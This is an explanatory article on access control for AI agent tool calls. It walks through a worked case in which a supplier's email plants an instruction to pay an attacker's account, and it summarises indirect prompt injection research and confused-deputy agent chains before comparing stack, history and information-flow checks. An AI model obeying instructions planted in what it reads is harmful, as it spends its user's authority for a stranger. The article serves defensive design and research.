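# Permission checks for tool calls triggered by untrusted content in AI agents

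## How an authorised agent comes to carry out an attacker's instruction

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act, for example by reading a mailbox, querying a database, sending a message or moving money. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as models that work with computer systems on a person's behalf by "calling tools in a loop". A tool call is a structured request by the model that makes software outside the model read, write, send or run something. Some tool calls only fetch information, while consequential calls change something or send information out, as a payment or an email does.

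Agents also read a lot of untrusted content, meaning text or data that someone other than the user or the operator (the organisation that runs the agent) could have written or altered. Examples include web pages, shared documents, incoming mail and messages from other agents. Because the agent makes tool calls with its user's permissions, a stranger whose text influences the model's actions can use those permissions. A permission check is software that determines whether a proposed tool call may run. Such checks are much older than language models. Java and .NET, for instance, had one for programs that mixed trusted and untrusted code.

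### The agent loop

A request goes round the loop in five steps.

1. The user types a request. The software around the model places it in the model's context, which is all the text the model receives as input, next to the operator's instructions and a description of each available tool.
2. The model produces output. This may be an answer for the user, or it may be a tool call: the name of a tool plus its arguments, such as an amount and an account number.
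3. The surrounding software parses the call and runs it, presenting a credential (a key or token that proves to the outside service who is asking).
4. The service does the work and returns a result, which the software appends to the context.
5. The model runs again on the longer context, and either proposes another call or finishes.

The problem begins when a tool call's result is added to the model's context. A supplier's email, for example, is then in the same text as the user's request, and the model computes its next output from all of it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the model's output only as a proposal and leave the decision to run the call to the system around the model.

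### Ana's payment

Ana works for a company that buys from several suppliers. She asks her assistant, "Pay order 118 and email me a summary of today's supplier emails." Ana and the assistant each have the permissions {read, pay, email}. The company's order database has {read, pay}, and a supplier's email has {read}.

The permissions given to a source, such as a database or an email, list the operations that the people who write into it are allowed to cause through it. The company keeps its suppliers' bank accounts in the order database, so an entry there can legitimately determine where a payment goes. A supplier's email can legitimately cause the assistant only to look something up, such as an attached invoice.

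The assistant reads the emails first, and one says to pay €4,800 to account X. Three calls follow:

- Call 1 pays €1,200 to the account stored for order 118.
- Call 2 pays €4,800 to account X.
- Call 3 emails the summary to Ana.

A good check allows calls 1 and 3 and refuses call 2.

Calls 1 and 2 use the same tool and credential and differ only in their arguments. A rule that permits every call the assistant has permission to make lets all three calls through. A rule that blocks every consequential call once the assistant has read untrusted content stops all three, so Ana gets neither her payment nor her summary. Blocking the payment and blocking the summary are both wrongful refusals, because the user wanted those calls and was entitled to them.

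### Why a valid credential and an allowed tool do not settle it

The terms used here come from computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder) defines a principal as the entity that receives authorisations and is therefore held accountable. In an agent system, a principal can be a person, an organisation, a program or another agent. Authenticating a principal means verifying its identity, and authorising it means granting it access. A permission is a particular form of access, such as reading or writing. Authority is the full set of operations a principal is entitled to bring about. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds the task grant, by which a user gives the agent part of her own authority under stated conditions. Ana's request is a task grant that covers one payment for one order.

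For call 2, the payment service checks that the credential is genuine and belongs to Ana's assistant, and that the assistant may make payments. Both checks pass, because the credential does not record that Ana asked only for order 118.

Zhou and Zhang describe the same failure with email. A user permits the agent to send a particular summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly in its policy. But the credential it then issues grants a general permission to send mail, so the mail service would accept it as valid even if the agent sent the summary to Bob. Each component follows its own rules, but the restriction is lost between the policy and the credential. Surapani and colleagues find the same lack of detail in OAuth, the widely used standard by which a user gives one service limited access to another. An OAuth scope such as "email.send" does not record the recipient or the task.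 A list of allowed tools proves even less, since it shows only which tools the agent can call.

Narrower credentials would help but would still leave a gap, because authorisation also depends on what has already happened. Suppose the first call succeeds but the confirmation is lost, so the assistant tries again. The second call matches Ana's request in every detail (order, account and amount), but it is unauthorised because she wanted to pay only once. As Zhou and Zhang point out, this cannot be determined from the credential alone. Detecting the repeat requires a record of the first attempt.

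### Indirect prompt injection

The email about account X is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in content the agent will read while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They showed that an attacker can steer an application without interacting with it directly, by planting text where the application is likely to retrieve it, whereas earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and test applications they built themselves.

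Their paper lists several routes. Hidden text on a web page reached the model when a user had the Bing sidebar open on that page. An attacker can also email an assistant that processes mail, as in Ana's case, or hide a prompt in code that a programmer will import. A short injection can tell the model to fetch a longer one. The attacker may not need to spell out the steps, since a stated goal can be enough for the model to work them out.

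Those demonstrations used models that are now old, and developers have since trained models to resist such text, but the underlying difficulty remains. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes detection, training and marking data as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none built in. Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem one solves and moves on from. Resistance inside the model usefully lowers the success rate of attacks, but it is not enough protection for an irreversible payment. An attacker can send the email again with different wording, and Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a guard that is right 99% of the time leaves the other 1%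 open to exploitation.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) measured how common these attacks are on the public web. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, for well-known injection phrases. This search alone mostly turned up articles about prompt injection. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious passage belonged to its page or looked out of place, and reviewed the results by hand. Many of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, or notices telling AI systems to stay away. A smaller number were meant to steal data or delete files, and this malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

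That figure counts text on pages. It doesn't measure whether any agent read the text, obeyed it or did any damage, so it gives no rate of successful attacks. Google published the growth without the absolute number, so the 32% could be a rise from very little. The researchers judged the malicious examples unsophisticated, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners. However, the scan would miss unusual wording and left out most social media. Because it crawled only public web pages, it also contains no private inboxes, which is where Ana's problem lies. Christodorescu and colleagues describe eleven attacks on agent products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Code, which show that injections can succeed but not how often.

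### The confused deputy

Security engineers call Ana's problem the "confused deputy", a name from Hardy (1988). *The Confused Deputy* tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there wrote statistics on its own use to a file in its home directory, so the engineers gave it a licence to write any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one day a user named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, and the debugging output overwrote the bills.

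The compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. A program in this position becomes a confused deputy when somebody gets it to use its own authority for a person who lacks it. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. Having the compiler check for the name of the billing file would fail because other sensitive files exist and more will be added. Blocking the whole directory would fail because some users may be entitled to write there. The same objections apply to Ana's assistant. Blocking account X doesn't protect against the next email, which will name account Y, and blocking every unfamiliar account stops the company from paying a new supplier.

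Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could at least find the line where each purpose applied. His remedy was to have the compiler hold a separate capability for each purpose, which is an unforgeable reference that names a file and carries the permission to use it. A language model has no such separate lines of code, which makes the agent harder to protect than the compiler in this respect. The request to pay €4,800 arrives as ordinary prose in the middle of a task about prose, so the NCSC suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

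The confusion can spread when several agents work together. Surapani and colleagues describe a case close to Ana's, in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message asks for a payment, and the agent passes that request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had only asked it to read the invoices. The finance agent has a valid credential, so it makes the payment. The bank, or whoever receives the final request, can verify the caller but cannot tell that the request originated in a stranger's message.

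### Influence and authority

One might conclude that untrusted content should have no effect on tool calls at all. That would make the agent useless. Ana wants a summary of her suppliers' emails, so call 3 *must* carry text that depends on them, including on the malicious one. (A good summary would probably mention it.)

A permission check must distinguish influence from authority. Influence is any effect of content on whether the agent makes a call or on the call's arguments. A document can have a great deal of influence by supplying facts, without having the authority to order anything. For example, the supplier's email may determine what Ana's summary contains, but not whom her company pays. Surapani and colleagues say the agent has permission to read the content but not to take instructions from it.

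Zhou and Zhang distinguish decisions that settle a choice the user has already allowed from decisions that enlarge what the user allowed. In their example, an agent has permission to send a report to a partner's contact person, and a trusted directory lists Alice as that person. Looking her up only settles who the recipient is. A retrieved document then contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well. This would widen the set of people who see the report, so only someone with the authority to widen it can agree. In Ana's case, the database entry for order 118 only identifies the account, while the email introduces a payment she never mentioned.

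The amount of influence a source has on an agent is a poor guide to the harm it can cause. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft has approval for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer carries minimal information but still decides whether confidential data leaves the organisation. A change of plan prompted by something the agent read is also not always an attack. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. It finds that the issue depends on a second one and summarises both, which the user would most likely welcome. They distinguish this from an injection by the provenance of the text that prompted the change (where it came from) and the scope of the change. Reading one more page is a much smaller departure from the original task than sending money to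 a new account.

Users can also deliberately give content authority. If Ana had asked her assistant to pay whatever invoices arrived that day, a supplier's email could legitimately influence payments, and {read} would be the wrong set for it. She would be taking a risk, and the check would need to apply limits such as a maximum amount or a list of known suppliers. Whether call 2 is authorised therefore depends on what Ana delegated as well as on the email's text.

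### The enforcement point

The model is a bad candidate for applying this distinction because the email has steered it. Security engineers instead place an enforcement point outside the model, which intercepts every call before it runs and can stop it. Operating systems have long had an equivalent, the reference monitor, which approves or rejects each request from an untrusted program. It follows the principle of complete mediation, which means that it checks every request against the policy, including requests that resemble earlier ones, and no request may bypass it.

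Surapani and colleagues compare six placements for this component and find a trade-off between knowledge and control. Software close to the model can detect that the assistant has just read a supplier's email, but it protects nothing if the agent can reach the payment service by some other path. The payment service can always refuse to pay, but it usually receives only a credential, an amount and an account number, so call 2 looks as ordinary as call 1.

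The enforcement point therefore depends on the records it receives. Surapani and colleagues distinguish between a record of who passed authority to whom and a record of where content came from and where it went. In Ana's case, the first record shows authority passing from Ana to the assistant, and it is the same for both payments. Only the second links €4,800 and account X to a supplier's email, and the software around an agent has to be built to keep that record.

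## Checking the permissions of every caller in the chain

Java, and later Microsoft's .NET, had a version of Ana's problem in which the untrusted material was code. Web browsers in the 1990s downloaded small Java programs called applets and ran them next to trusted library code. An applet wasn't allowed to read the user's files, but it could call a library procedure that was. Microsoft's *Introduction to Code Access Security* uses the term "luring attack" for less-trusted code calling highly trusted code to do something unauthorised. The library is then a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

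Java at first distinguished only between trusted local code and untrusted applets. According to *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java, this became too coarse as the libraries grew, because all trusted code could reach every new resource, including database connections and network servers. Java 1.2 therefore treated all code as untrusted by default, and users granted specific permissions to specific programs. Java and .NET both used stack inspection to decide whose permissions count when one piece of code calls another. Stack inspection is a whole-chain privilege check, a rule that allows an action only if every principal on the recorded chain holds the permission for it.

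### The stack walk

The chain here is the call stack, a list of the procedure calls that have started but not yet returned. Each entry is called a frame. The runtime (the software that executes the program) adds a frame when one procedure calls another and removes it when the called procedure returns. The runtime already needs this list to know where to resume, so the security check can use it with almost no extra record-keeping.

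When the runtime loads a piece of code, it gives that code a fixed set of static permissions. A policy chooses the set from evidence about where the code came from and who wrote it. Any procedure that protects a sensitive resource must request a check before using it. The check runs as follows, in OpenJDK's own pseudocode and in the general version by Wallach and Felten (1998), in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection*:

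1. Start at the newest frame.
2. If the code in that frame lacks the permission, refuse the operation and raise an error.
3. If the code has the permission and has explicitly asserted its privilege, stop and allow the operation.
4. Otherwise move to the next older frame and repeat from step 2.
5. If no frames remain, allow the operation.

Early implementations handled step 5 differently. Sun (then Java's owner) and Microsoft allowed the operation, whereas Netscape's browser refused it unless some frame had asserted the privilege. They also differed on new threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side, each with its own stack. An applet might start a new thread so that the check would not find the applet's earlier frames on the stack. To prevent this, Sun and Microsoft passed the creating frame's security state to the new stack, while Netscape started the new stack with no privileges.

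### The rule as an intersection

Without assertions, the walk amounts to one operation on sets. If the stack has frames 1 to *n* and frame *i* has the static permissions *Sᵢ*, the permissions in force are

*D* = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *Sₙ*

and an operation that needs permission *p* may run only if *p* is in *D*. Fournet and Gordon (2002), in *Stack Inspection*, describe *D* as the access rights of a compound principal made up of everyone on the stack. Another call can shrink *D* or leave it unchanged but never enlarge it, so code can't gain a permission by calling something more powerful than itself.

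Suppose Ana's assistant uses a third-party plug-in that extracts figures from invoices. Her company knows little about its author and gives it only {read}. The payment tool has {read, pay}. While the plug-in is running, it calls the payment tool and asks for a transfer. If Ana counts as the oldest entry, because the assistant is working for her, the chain is Ana, assistant, plug-in, payment tool:

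{read, pay, email} ∩ {read, pay, email} ∩ {read} ∩ {read, pay} = {read}

The result doesn't contain pay, so the runtime refuses.

Checking only the payment tool's immediate caller would also have caught this. But the plug-in could get around that check by having one of the assistant's own helper procedures, which has full permissions, call the payment tool. The whole-chain check would still refuse the call, because the plug-in's frame is further down the stack and its {read} is part of the intersection.

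### Asserting a privilege

A strict intersection would break many harmless programs. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) gives the example of an application that may not read files but uses Java's date and time library. The library has to read its own time-zone database, and the walk would refuse the read because the application lacks permission. The library therefore asserts its own privilege, through a method called doPrivileged in Java and Assert in .NET. Step 3 then stops the walk at the asserting frame, so the permissions of older callers no longer matter.

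In Fournet and Gordon's notation, when code with static permissions *S* asserts a set *R*, the permissions in force change from *D* to *D* ∪ (*R* ∩ *S*). Because of the intersection with *S*, code can assert only permissions it already has, so the plug-in gains nothing by asserting pay, which it lacks.

Microsoft's *Using the Assert Method* describes a longer chain, in which A calls B, B calls C, C calls E and E calls F. C holds and asserts the right to read every file on the C drive. Further along, the program requests a check for the right to read text files on that drive. E has this right, so the walk continues to C, where it stops because C's assertion covers the request. The walk never reaches A and B, which have no file permissions.

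An assertion thus exempts everyone who called the asserting code from the check. Microsoft warns developers not to assert the right to write files in code that writes to a file named by its caller, which is what Hardy's compiler did with the billing file. In Microsoft's example of safe practice, a library procedure that deletes a file first checks that all its callers may write to the file they named. It then asserts only the permission to call the operating system directly, a method chosen by the procedure rather than the caller. Ana's payment tool could likewise safely assert the right to write to its own log, but if it asserted the pay permission, the plug-in could send money to anyone.

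These exceptions easily go wrong, as later changes to Java and .NET show. Java 8 added a way to assert some permissions while the walk continues for the others, which Mullan (2011) had proposed in *JEP 140*. .NET had the opposite operation, Deny, but using it before calling untrusted code did not reliably withhold a permission, because the code's static permissions stayed the same. Dai (2009) explains in *Exploring the .NET Framework 4 Security Model* that the untrusted code could assert the permission itself, and the walk would stop at that assertion before reaching the Deny. Microsoft deprecated Deny for this reason.

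### The check as a proof

Critics thought stack inspection was ad hoc because it was defined only as a search through a data structure that Java happened to use. Wallach and Felten responded by translating it into a logic that Abadi, Burrows, Lampson and Plotkin designed for reasoning about access control.

The logic has a few basic forms. "*A* says *s*" means principal *A* supports the statement *s*, which may be false. "*A* speaks for *B*" means that if *A* says something, one may treat *B* as having said it too. "Ok(*T*)" means access to resource *T* is allowed at this point. A policy lists which principals speak for which resources.

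Each frame has a list of statements, its "belief set". When one frame calls another, the new frame receives the caller's statements with the caller's name attached. In the plug-in case:

- The assistant enables payments, which puts Ok(pay) on its own list.
- It calls the plug-in, whose list now contains "assistant says Ok(pay)".
- The plug-in calls the payment tool, whose list now contains "plug-in says assistant says Ok(pay)".

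Ok(pay) follows from the last statement only if every principal named in it speaks for pay. The assistant does but the plug-in doesn't, so no proof exists and the runtime refuses the call. The plug-in could add Ok(pay) to its own list, but the payment tool would receive this as "plug-in says Ok(pay)", which doesn't prove Ok(pay) either.

Wallach and Felten proved that their decision procedure always finishes and that it is sound, meaning that whenever it allows access, the logic contains a proof that access is allowed. Their third theorem is that the procedure gives the same answers as the stack walk, although the printed proof leaves out procedure returns and the operations that cancel a privilege, which they considered easy to add. They could only conjecture that the procedure is complete, meaning that whenever it refuses access, no proof exists. If the conjecture is false, the procedure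 might refuse some legitimate access but would still not grant any improperly.

These results show that the stack walk correctly enforces a clear rule about who supports a request, but not that the rule covers everything that matters to security. The logic's inputs are the policy, the identity of each frame's code, and the statements that frames make and pass on when they call each other. Fournet and Gordon later tried to describe what a program as a whole gains from the check and found it "surprisingly hard to state a useful theorem".

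### Carrying the result along

The translation also led to a different way of running the check. Wallach and Felten noticed that reordering or repeating the names in a statement doesn't change the decision, just as reordering or repeating sets doesn't change their intersection. The number of principals and resources is also finite, so the number of distinct security states is finite, and a program can store the current state as a small value.

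In security-passing style, every procedure receives this value as an extra, hidden argument. The assistant passes {read, pay, email} to the plug-in. The plug-in's own permissions reduce this to {read}, and the payment tool receives {read}. The tool only has to check that one set and doesn't need to inspect the stack.

A program can add the hidden argument automatically by rewriting other programs as they load. The rewritten code runs on any Java system, even one without stack inspection, and the compiler can optimise it like any other code. But the rewritten program must maintain the hidden argument on every call, including the many that never lead to a check. Fournet and Gordon thought walking the stack on demand was probably more efficient, and most implementations did that.

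The hidden argument also helps with agents, because their tools often run on other companies' machines, where there is no shared stack to walk. Wallach and Felten described how one machine could send its security state to another along with a request. The receiving machine attributes each statement to the sending machine and ignores it unless it trusts that machine. A malicious sender gains nothing by sending false statements, because it can do no better than ask for access in its own name. Wallach and Felten had not built this when they published, and chains of delegated agents raise further problems.

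### Calls 1 and 2 under the rule

Ana's supplier emails test the rule in a different way. Suppose the company gives the email reader the strictest reasonable permission set, {read}, which is also the set for the emails it fetches. The assistant calls the reader, which returns the text of the emails, and the runtime removes the reader's frame. The order database then returns its lookup, and the runtime removes that frame too. Then the model proposes the two payments.

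| Request to pay | On the stack, oldest first | Permissions in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the plug-in, while it runs | Ana, assistant, plug-in, payment tool | {read} | Refused |
| From the email reader, while it runs | Ana, assistant, email reader, payment tool | {read} | Refused |
| Call 1: €1,200 to the account for order 118 | Ana, assistant, payment tool | {read, pay} | Allowed |
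| Call 2: €4,800 to account X | Ana, assistant, payment tool | {read, pay} | Allowed |

The check would stop an email reader that tried to pay someone, for example because an attacker had tampered with its code. But it allows call 2, because the reader returned before the model proposed either payment. The two payments therefore have identical stacks, so the check gives the same result for both.

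### A safe default and its price

The best argument for stack inspection is that it protects code whose programmer never thought about security. Fournet and Gordon give the example of a trusted procedure that displays a file by calling one procedure to read it and another to put the text on the screen. The display procedure contains no security code. If an applet calls it to display a secret file, the check inside the reading procedure finds the applet on the stack and blocks the read, but the
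same call from a trusted program succeeds. Without the whole-chain rule, the display procedure would need its own check, and its programmer would have had to foresee the applet to write one.

Mistakes therefore tend to be safe. If a developer forgets to assert a privilege, the system wrongly refuses a call, which someone will notice and report. In a system that checks only the immediate caller, a forgotten check leaves a hole that nobody may notice until an attacker uses it. When trusted code calls an untrusted object's method, the rule also prevents that method from using its caller's greater permissions.

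Checking every caller spreads permissions to code that otherwise wouldn't need them. If a library needs to read a configuration file, every application that calls the library must also have permission to read that file, even if the application has no other use for it. OpenJDK points out that this defeats the principle of least privilege, under which each piece of code should have only the permissions it needs. The library's developer can prevent the spread with assertions, but the rules for writing them safely are, in OpenJDK's words, "far beyond the interest of most developers". Many developers gave their applications every permission. Within Java's own libraries, Mullan and Buckley count over 1,000 methods that must check permissions and over 1,200 that must raise their own privileges.

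The walk also takes time in proportion to the depth of the stack. Fournet and Gordon describe Microsoft's recommended shortcut of checking a permission once, early on, and then asserting it so that later walks end sooner. Some developers used assertions alone to speed up their programs. Microsoft's *All About Assert Part III* warns against this, since an assertion with no check before it exempts the callers from the check.

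Checking every caller also limits the optimisations a compiler can use. Inlining, for instance, copies the body of a short procedure into its caller. This merges two frames into one, so the copied code may run with the wrong permissions. Tail-call elimination causes a more serious problem. When a procedure's last step is to call another, the compiler can discard the first procedure's frame early to save memory. Suppose a trusted program calls an applet, and the applet's last step is to ask a trusted procedure to display a secret file. If the compiler has discarded the applet's frame before the check runs, the check finds only trusted code. Most systems with stack inspection therefore restrict tail calls. Fournet and Gordon proved that the optimisation is safe if the called procedure has no permissions that its caller lacks and the caller has asserted nothing. An agent system would lose evidence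 in the same way if it deleted an agent from its records as soon as that agent handed over a task.

### Why Java and .NET retired the check

The two platforms no longer use stack inspection for security. .NET's version was part of Code Access Security. In .NET Framework 4, Microsoft turned off the policy that assigned permissions across a whole machine, though its *Summary of Changes in Code Access Security* notes that the permissions themselves stayed in use. Dai writes that the policy was powerful but extremely difficult to get right. Applications stopped working when people moved them to a network drive, and the policy didn't restrict native code (programs that run directly on the operating system).

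Dai also describes a problem with having many levels of trust in one program. Developers rarely hardened partly trusted code against attack, so the least trusted code could exploit code with slightly more permissions. He asks whether anyone can be sure that every combination of calls between the levels is secure. Microsoft replaced the many levels with two, and then dropped Code Access Security from newer versions of .NET. Microsoft says it no longer treats Code Access Security as a security boundary, because .NET Framework contains too many cases in which code can gain privileges. It recommends operating system boundaries instead, such as containers and separate user accounts.

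Java's version belonged to a component called the Security Manager. OpenJDK deprecated it in Java 17 and permanently disabled it in Java 24. *JEP 411* gives several reasons:

- Browsers no longer run applets, so the main source of hostile code has gone.
- A developer who wants to restrict one operation has to list the permissions for every other operation the program performs.
- The check is slow enough that Java left it off by default.
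- Few applications ever used it, and every new library feature had to work with it anyway.

Mullan and Buckley add that, in their experience, most of the few applications that enabled the Security Manager granted all permissions to their own code. They saw hardly any discussion of the warnings that Java 17 began to show. In *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, Firmstone objected to the decision on the grounds of least privilege.

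The maintainers wrote these documents to justify removing a feature they were tired of maintaining. Low adoption is weak evidence against the rule itself, because Java shipped with the check turned off, which OpenJDK concedes made developers even less interested in it. Some of the other reasons for removing it don't apply to agents. Applets ran code from strangers next to trusted code, and although applets have disappeared, third-party plug-ins bring that situation back. An agent may have a few dozen tools, so its developers would not need to maintain checks in a thousand library methods.

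The trouble with permissions is more likely to carry over to agents. If a check often refuses calls that the user wanted, someone will eventually grant every permission to stop the errors, and people who run agents are probably no more patient than Java developers were. Dai's worry about many levels of trust also applies, since an agent may combine plug-ins, tools and other agents from a dozen suppliers.

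One of the reasons applies directly to Ana's case. OpenJDK reports that the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list, including improper input validation. Mullan and Buckley write that most current threats involve "malicious data", against which the Security Manager defends poorly. The email that names account X is malicious data. It contains no program for the runtime to load or give permissions to, and it caused damage through a model that was entitled to read it.

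## Causes of an action that the call stack does not show

The stack walk checks only code that has started and not yet returned. Suppose procedure A calls B, B returns, and A then calls C. When C requests a permission check, the stack holds A and C but not B, even if A passed C a value from B. In *Access Control based on Execution History*, Abadi and Fournet (2003) designed an alternative to stack inspection to handle this case.

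In their simplest example, a trusted program calls an untrusted plug-in to get the name of a temporary file, then deletes that file. The plug-in returns the name of the password file. By the time the delete procedure checks permissions, the plug-in has returned and only trusted code is on the stack, so the deletion goes ahead. Stack inspection protects a trusted procedure only from its callers, not from the procedures it calls.

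Abadi and Fournet consider it impractical to expect the program to check the name. The calling code may be an old library whose programmer never thought about security. The programmer also may not know which procedure the code will call, because object-oriented programs often select it only at run time.

The danger in a returned value can also be hard to detect. In another of their examples, the untrusted code returns an object of a trusted library class that stores the name of the password file. The main program calls the object's start method, which deletes the file. The main program can't look inside the object, and its programmer may not know that starting it deletes anything. Exceptions, which are error signals that pass control to a handler elsewhere in the program, cause a similar problem. A plug-in changes the file name that trusted code has stored for its temporary file, then raises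 an exception. The trusted handler cleans up by deleting the file with the new name, after the runtime has already discarded the plug-in's frame.

### The history rule

Abadi and Fournet's runtime keeps a set of current permissions *D*, usually one for each thread. Whenever a piece of code with static permissions *S* runs, the runtime replaces *D* with

*D′* = *D* ∩ *S*

Unlike stack inspection, the history rule does not restore a caller's earlier permissions when the procedure it called returns. In the plug-in example, *D* loses the permission to delete files as soon as the plug-in runs, so the later deletion fails.

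This simplifies the check, because the runtime reads one variable instead of walking the stack. The compiler can also discard stack frames early, since security checks no longer use them. With the same static permissions, the permissions granted under the history rule are always a subset of those granted under the stack rule, so moving an old program to the history rule can cause new refusals but can't open new security holes.

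The new refusals are the difficulty. *D* shrinks with every less trusted component that runs, so trusted code needs a way to restore permissions. Abadi and Fournet describe two. "Grant" works much like Java's doPrivileged and raises permissions for one block of code. "Accept" is for code that has called something less trusted. It saves *D*, runs the untrusted code, checks the outcome, and then restores a chosen set of permissions *P*:

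*D″* = *D′* ∪ (*D* ∩ *P*)

Here *D′* is the set that remained after the untrusted code ran. Whoever writes an Accept takes responsibility for how the untrusted code affects the rest of the program. If programmers put an Accept around every call to less trusted code, the program behaves as it would under stack inspection, and the protection disappears. Abadi and Fournet expected existing libraries to need few Accepts. They had little chance to test this, because they wrote only parts of the model in C# and did not build it into .NET.

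They describe the rule as a practical approximation that tracks which code has run but not where its data went.

### The information rule

Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann (2007), in *Beyond Stack Inspection*, track the data as well. Their rule keeps the stack walk and adds a label to every value, together with a control label for the point the program has reached. Each label is a set of permissions. When code with static permissions *S* stores a value that it computed from inputs with labels *L*₁ to *Lₖ*, the new value gets the label

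*L* = *P* ∩ *S* ∩ *L*₁ ∩ … ∩ *Lₖ*

where *P* is the control label. *P* records influence that doesn't involve copying any data. Suppose a program contains the line "if the email mentions a new account, set the account to X". X is a constant in the program, so no text moves from the email to the payment, but the email still decides who gets the money. Inside such a branch, *P* shrinks to its intersection with the label of the condition. After the branch, *P* returns to its earlier value.

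A branch that the program skips can also affect an action. If the email doesn't mention a new account, the payment goes to the old one, so the destination still depends on the email. The runtime must therefore estimate which variables the skipped branch could have changed and lower their labels.

An operation that needs permission *p* may run only if the stack walk succeeds and *p* is in the label of every value the operation reads. Asserting a privilege still stops the stack walk early, but it does not change the value labels.

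Pistoia and colleagues compare the rules on three short Java programs:

- A program that may write to any file asks a component with no permissions for a file name. The component returns the name of the password file, and the program opens that file for writing.
- A program calls a component with no permissions, which prints a start-up message and returns. The program then opens the password file, using a name from its own code.
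- A trusted library opens its log file inside a doPrivileged block. It keeps the log's name in a variable that any client can change, and a client with no permissions changes it to the password file.

| Program | Stack rule | History rule | Information rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned code supplied the file name | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Returned code only printed a message | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
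| Client changed the name used in privileged code | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |

In the start-up message program, the history rule blocks an operation that the component did not influence. If the programmer swaps the two lines to put the message last, the history rule allows the same operation. Pistoia and colleagues point out that such a failure can stay hidden until the components run in an untested order. In the log file program, the assertion exempts the client under the stack rule, and Grant does the same under the history rule, so only the label on the file name shows the client's influence.

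The information rule gives the right answer for each program, as expected, since its designers chose the programs. But they based the programs on problems in the code of Eclipse, a widely used programming tool whose developers were adapting it to run with Java's security checks switched on. In one case, a privileged block read a system setting whose name depended, through a series of assignments, on a component that had no permission to read it. Removing the privilege assertion wouldn't have helped, because that component was not on the stack.

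Pistoia and colleagues also proved a form of noninterference, meaning here that if the checks on a value succeed, untrusted inputs have not influenced it. The proof is for a small model language and covers only runs that finish, and the published version leaves out the heap (the memory where a program keeps its objects). They had implemented only the part that detects outside influence on variables in privileged code, so they had not measured the full rule's overhead.

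### Calls 1 and 2 under the three rules

The stack rule allows both of the payments that Ana's assistant proposes, because the email reader has already returned. Under the history rule, the assistant starts with all three permissions. It then runs the email reader, the order database and the payment tool:

{read, pay, email} ∩ {read} ∩ {read, pay} ∩ {read, pay} = {read}

The resulting set doesn't include pay, so the runtime refuses both payments. If the assistant had paid for order 118 before it opened the emails, the set would have been {read, pay} and call 1 would have passed. Ana has no reason to care whether the assistant pays or opens the emails first, and she wouldn't know why her payment had failed.

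Call 3, the summary, fails in either order. Neither the order database nor the payment tool has the email permission, so the assistant loses it at the first lookup. Ana's company could reasonably put an Accept around the database call. An Accept around the email reader is harder to justify, because it should include a check of the result. A program can check that a returned file name lies in the temporary folder, but no comparable check can establish that a page of a supplier's prose will have no bad effect on a language model. Without such a check, the Accept lets call 2 through again.

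Value labels distinguish the two payments. The account and amount for call 1 come from the order database, so their labels are {read, pay}. Those for call 2 come from the email, so their labels are {read}. A check that requires pay in each argument's label allows call 1 and refuses call 2, whatever order the assistant works in. The check depends on software outside the model to track where each argument came from, which takes some work once the model has retyped the argument.

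This result no longer holds once the control label is applied. The model chose to make call 1 after processing a context that included the supplier's email. If that choice counts as a branch, its condition depends on Ana's request, the database entry and the email. The control label is then {read, pay, email} ∩ {read, pay} ∩ {read} = {read}, and everything the model writes after the choice gets this label, including the correct account for order 118.

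| Rule | Call 1 | Call 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stack | Allowed | Allowed |
| History | Refused | Refused |
| Information, counting only influence on the arguments | Allowed | Refused |
| Information, also counting influence on the model's choice | Refused | Refused |

An ordinary program avoids this outcome because its branches are small. Each condition tests one or two values, and the control label reverts when the branch ends. Software outside a language model can't find such a boundary in the model's output. It also can't estimate the skipped branches, because the model could have proposed any call with any arguments. If the designer counts every possible influence on the choice, the information rule becomes about as restrictive as the history rule.

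### Influence on the choice and influence on the arguments

A check that covers only a call's arguments can miss untrusted content that caused the call. Suppose a supplier's email tells the assistant that all open orders are overdue and need paying today. The model looks up the open orders in the database, finds order 119, and proposes a payment with the amount and account stored there. The argument check allows the call because every argument comes from a source with the pay permission. But Ana asked for only one payment, and the email caused this additional one. The attacker can't send the money to a new account this way, but a supplier already in the database might benefit from being paid early.

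*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes two kinds of record. Each protected argument has a list of everything that may have influenced it. The call itself has a separate list of everything that may have influenced whether the agent makes the call, repeats it, schedules it, or puts it in a certain order or batch. The lists are meant to capture "provenance of influence, not only provenance of bytes". For example, a tool's name may come letter for letter from a trusted registry even though text in an untrusted log file caused the model to select it.

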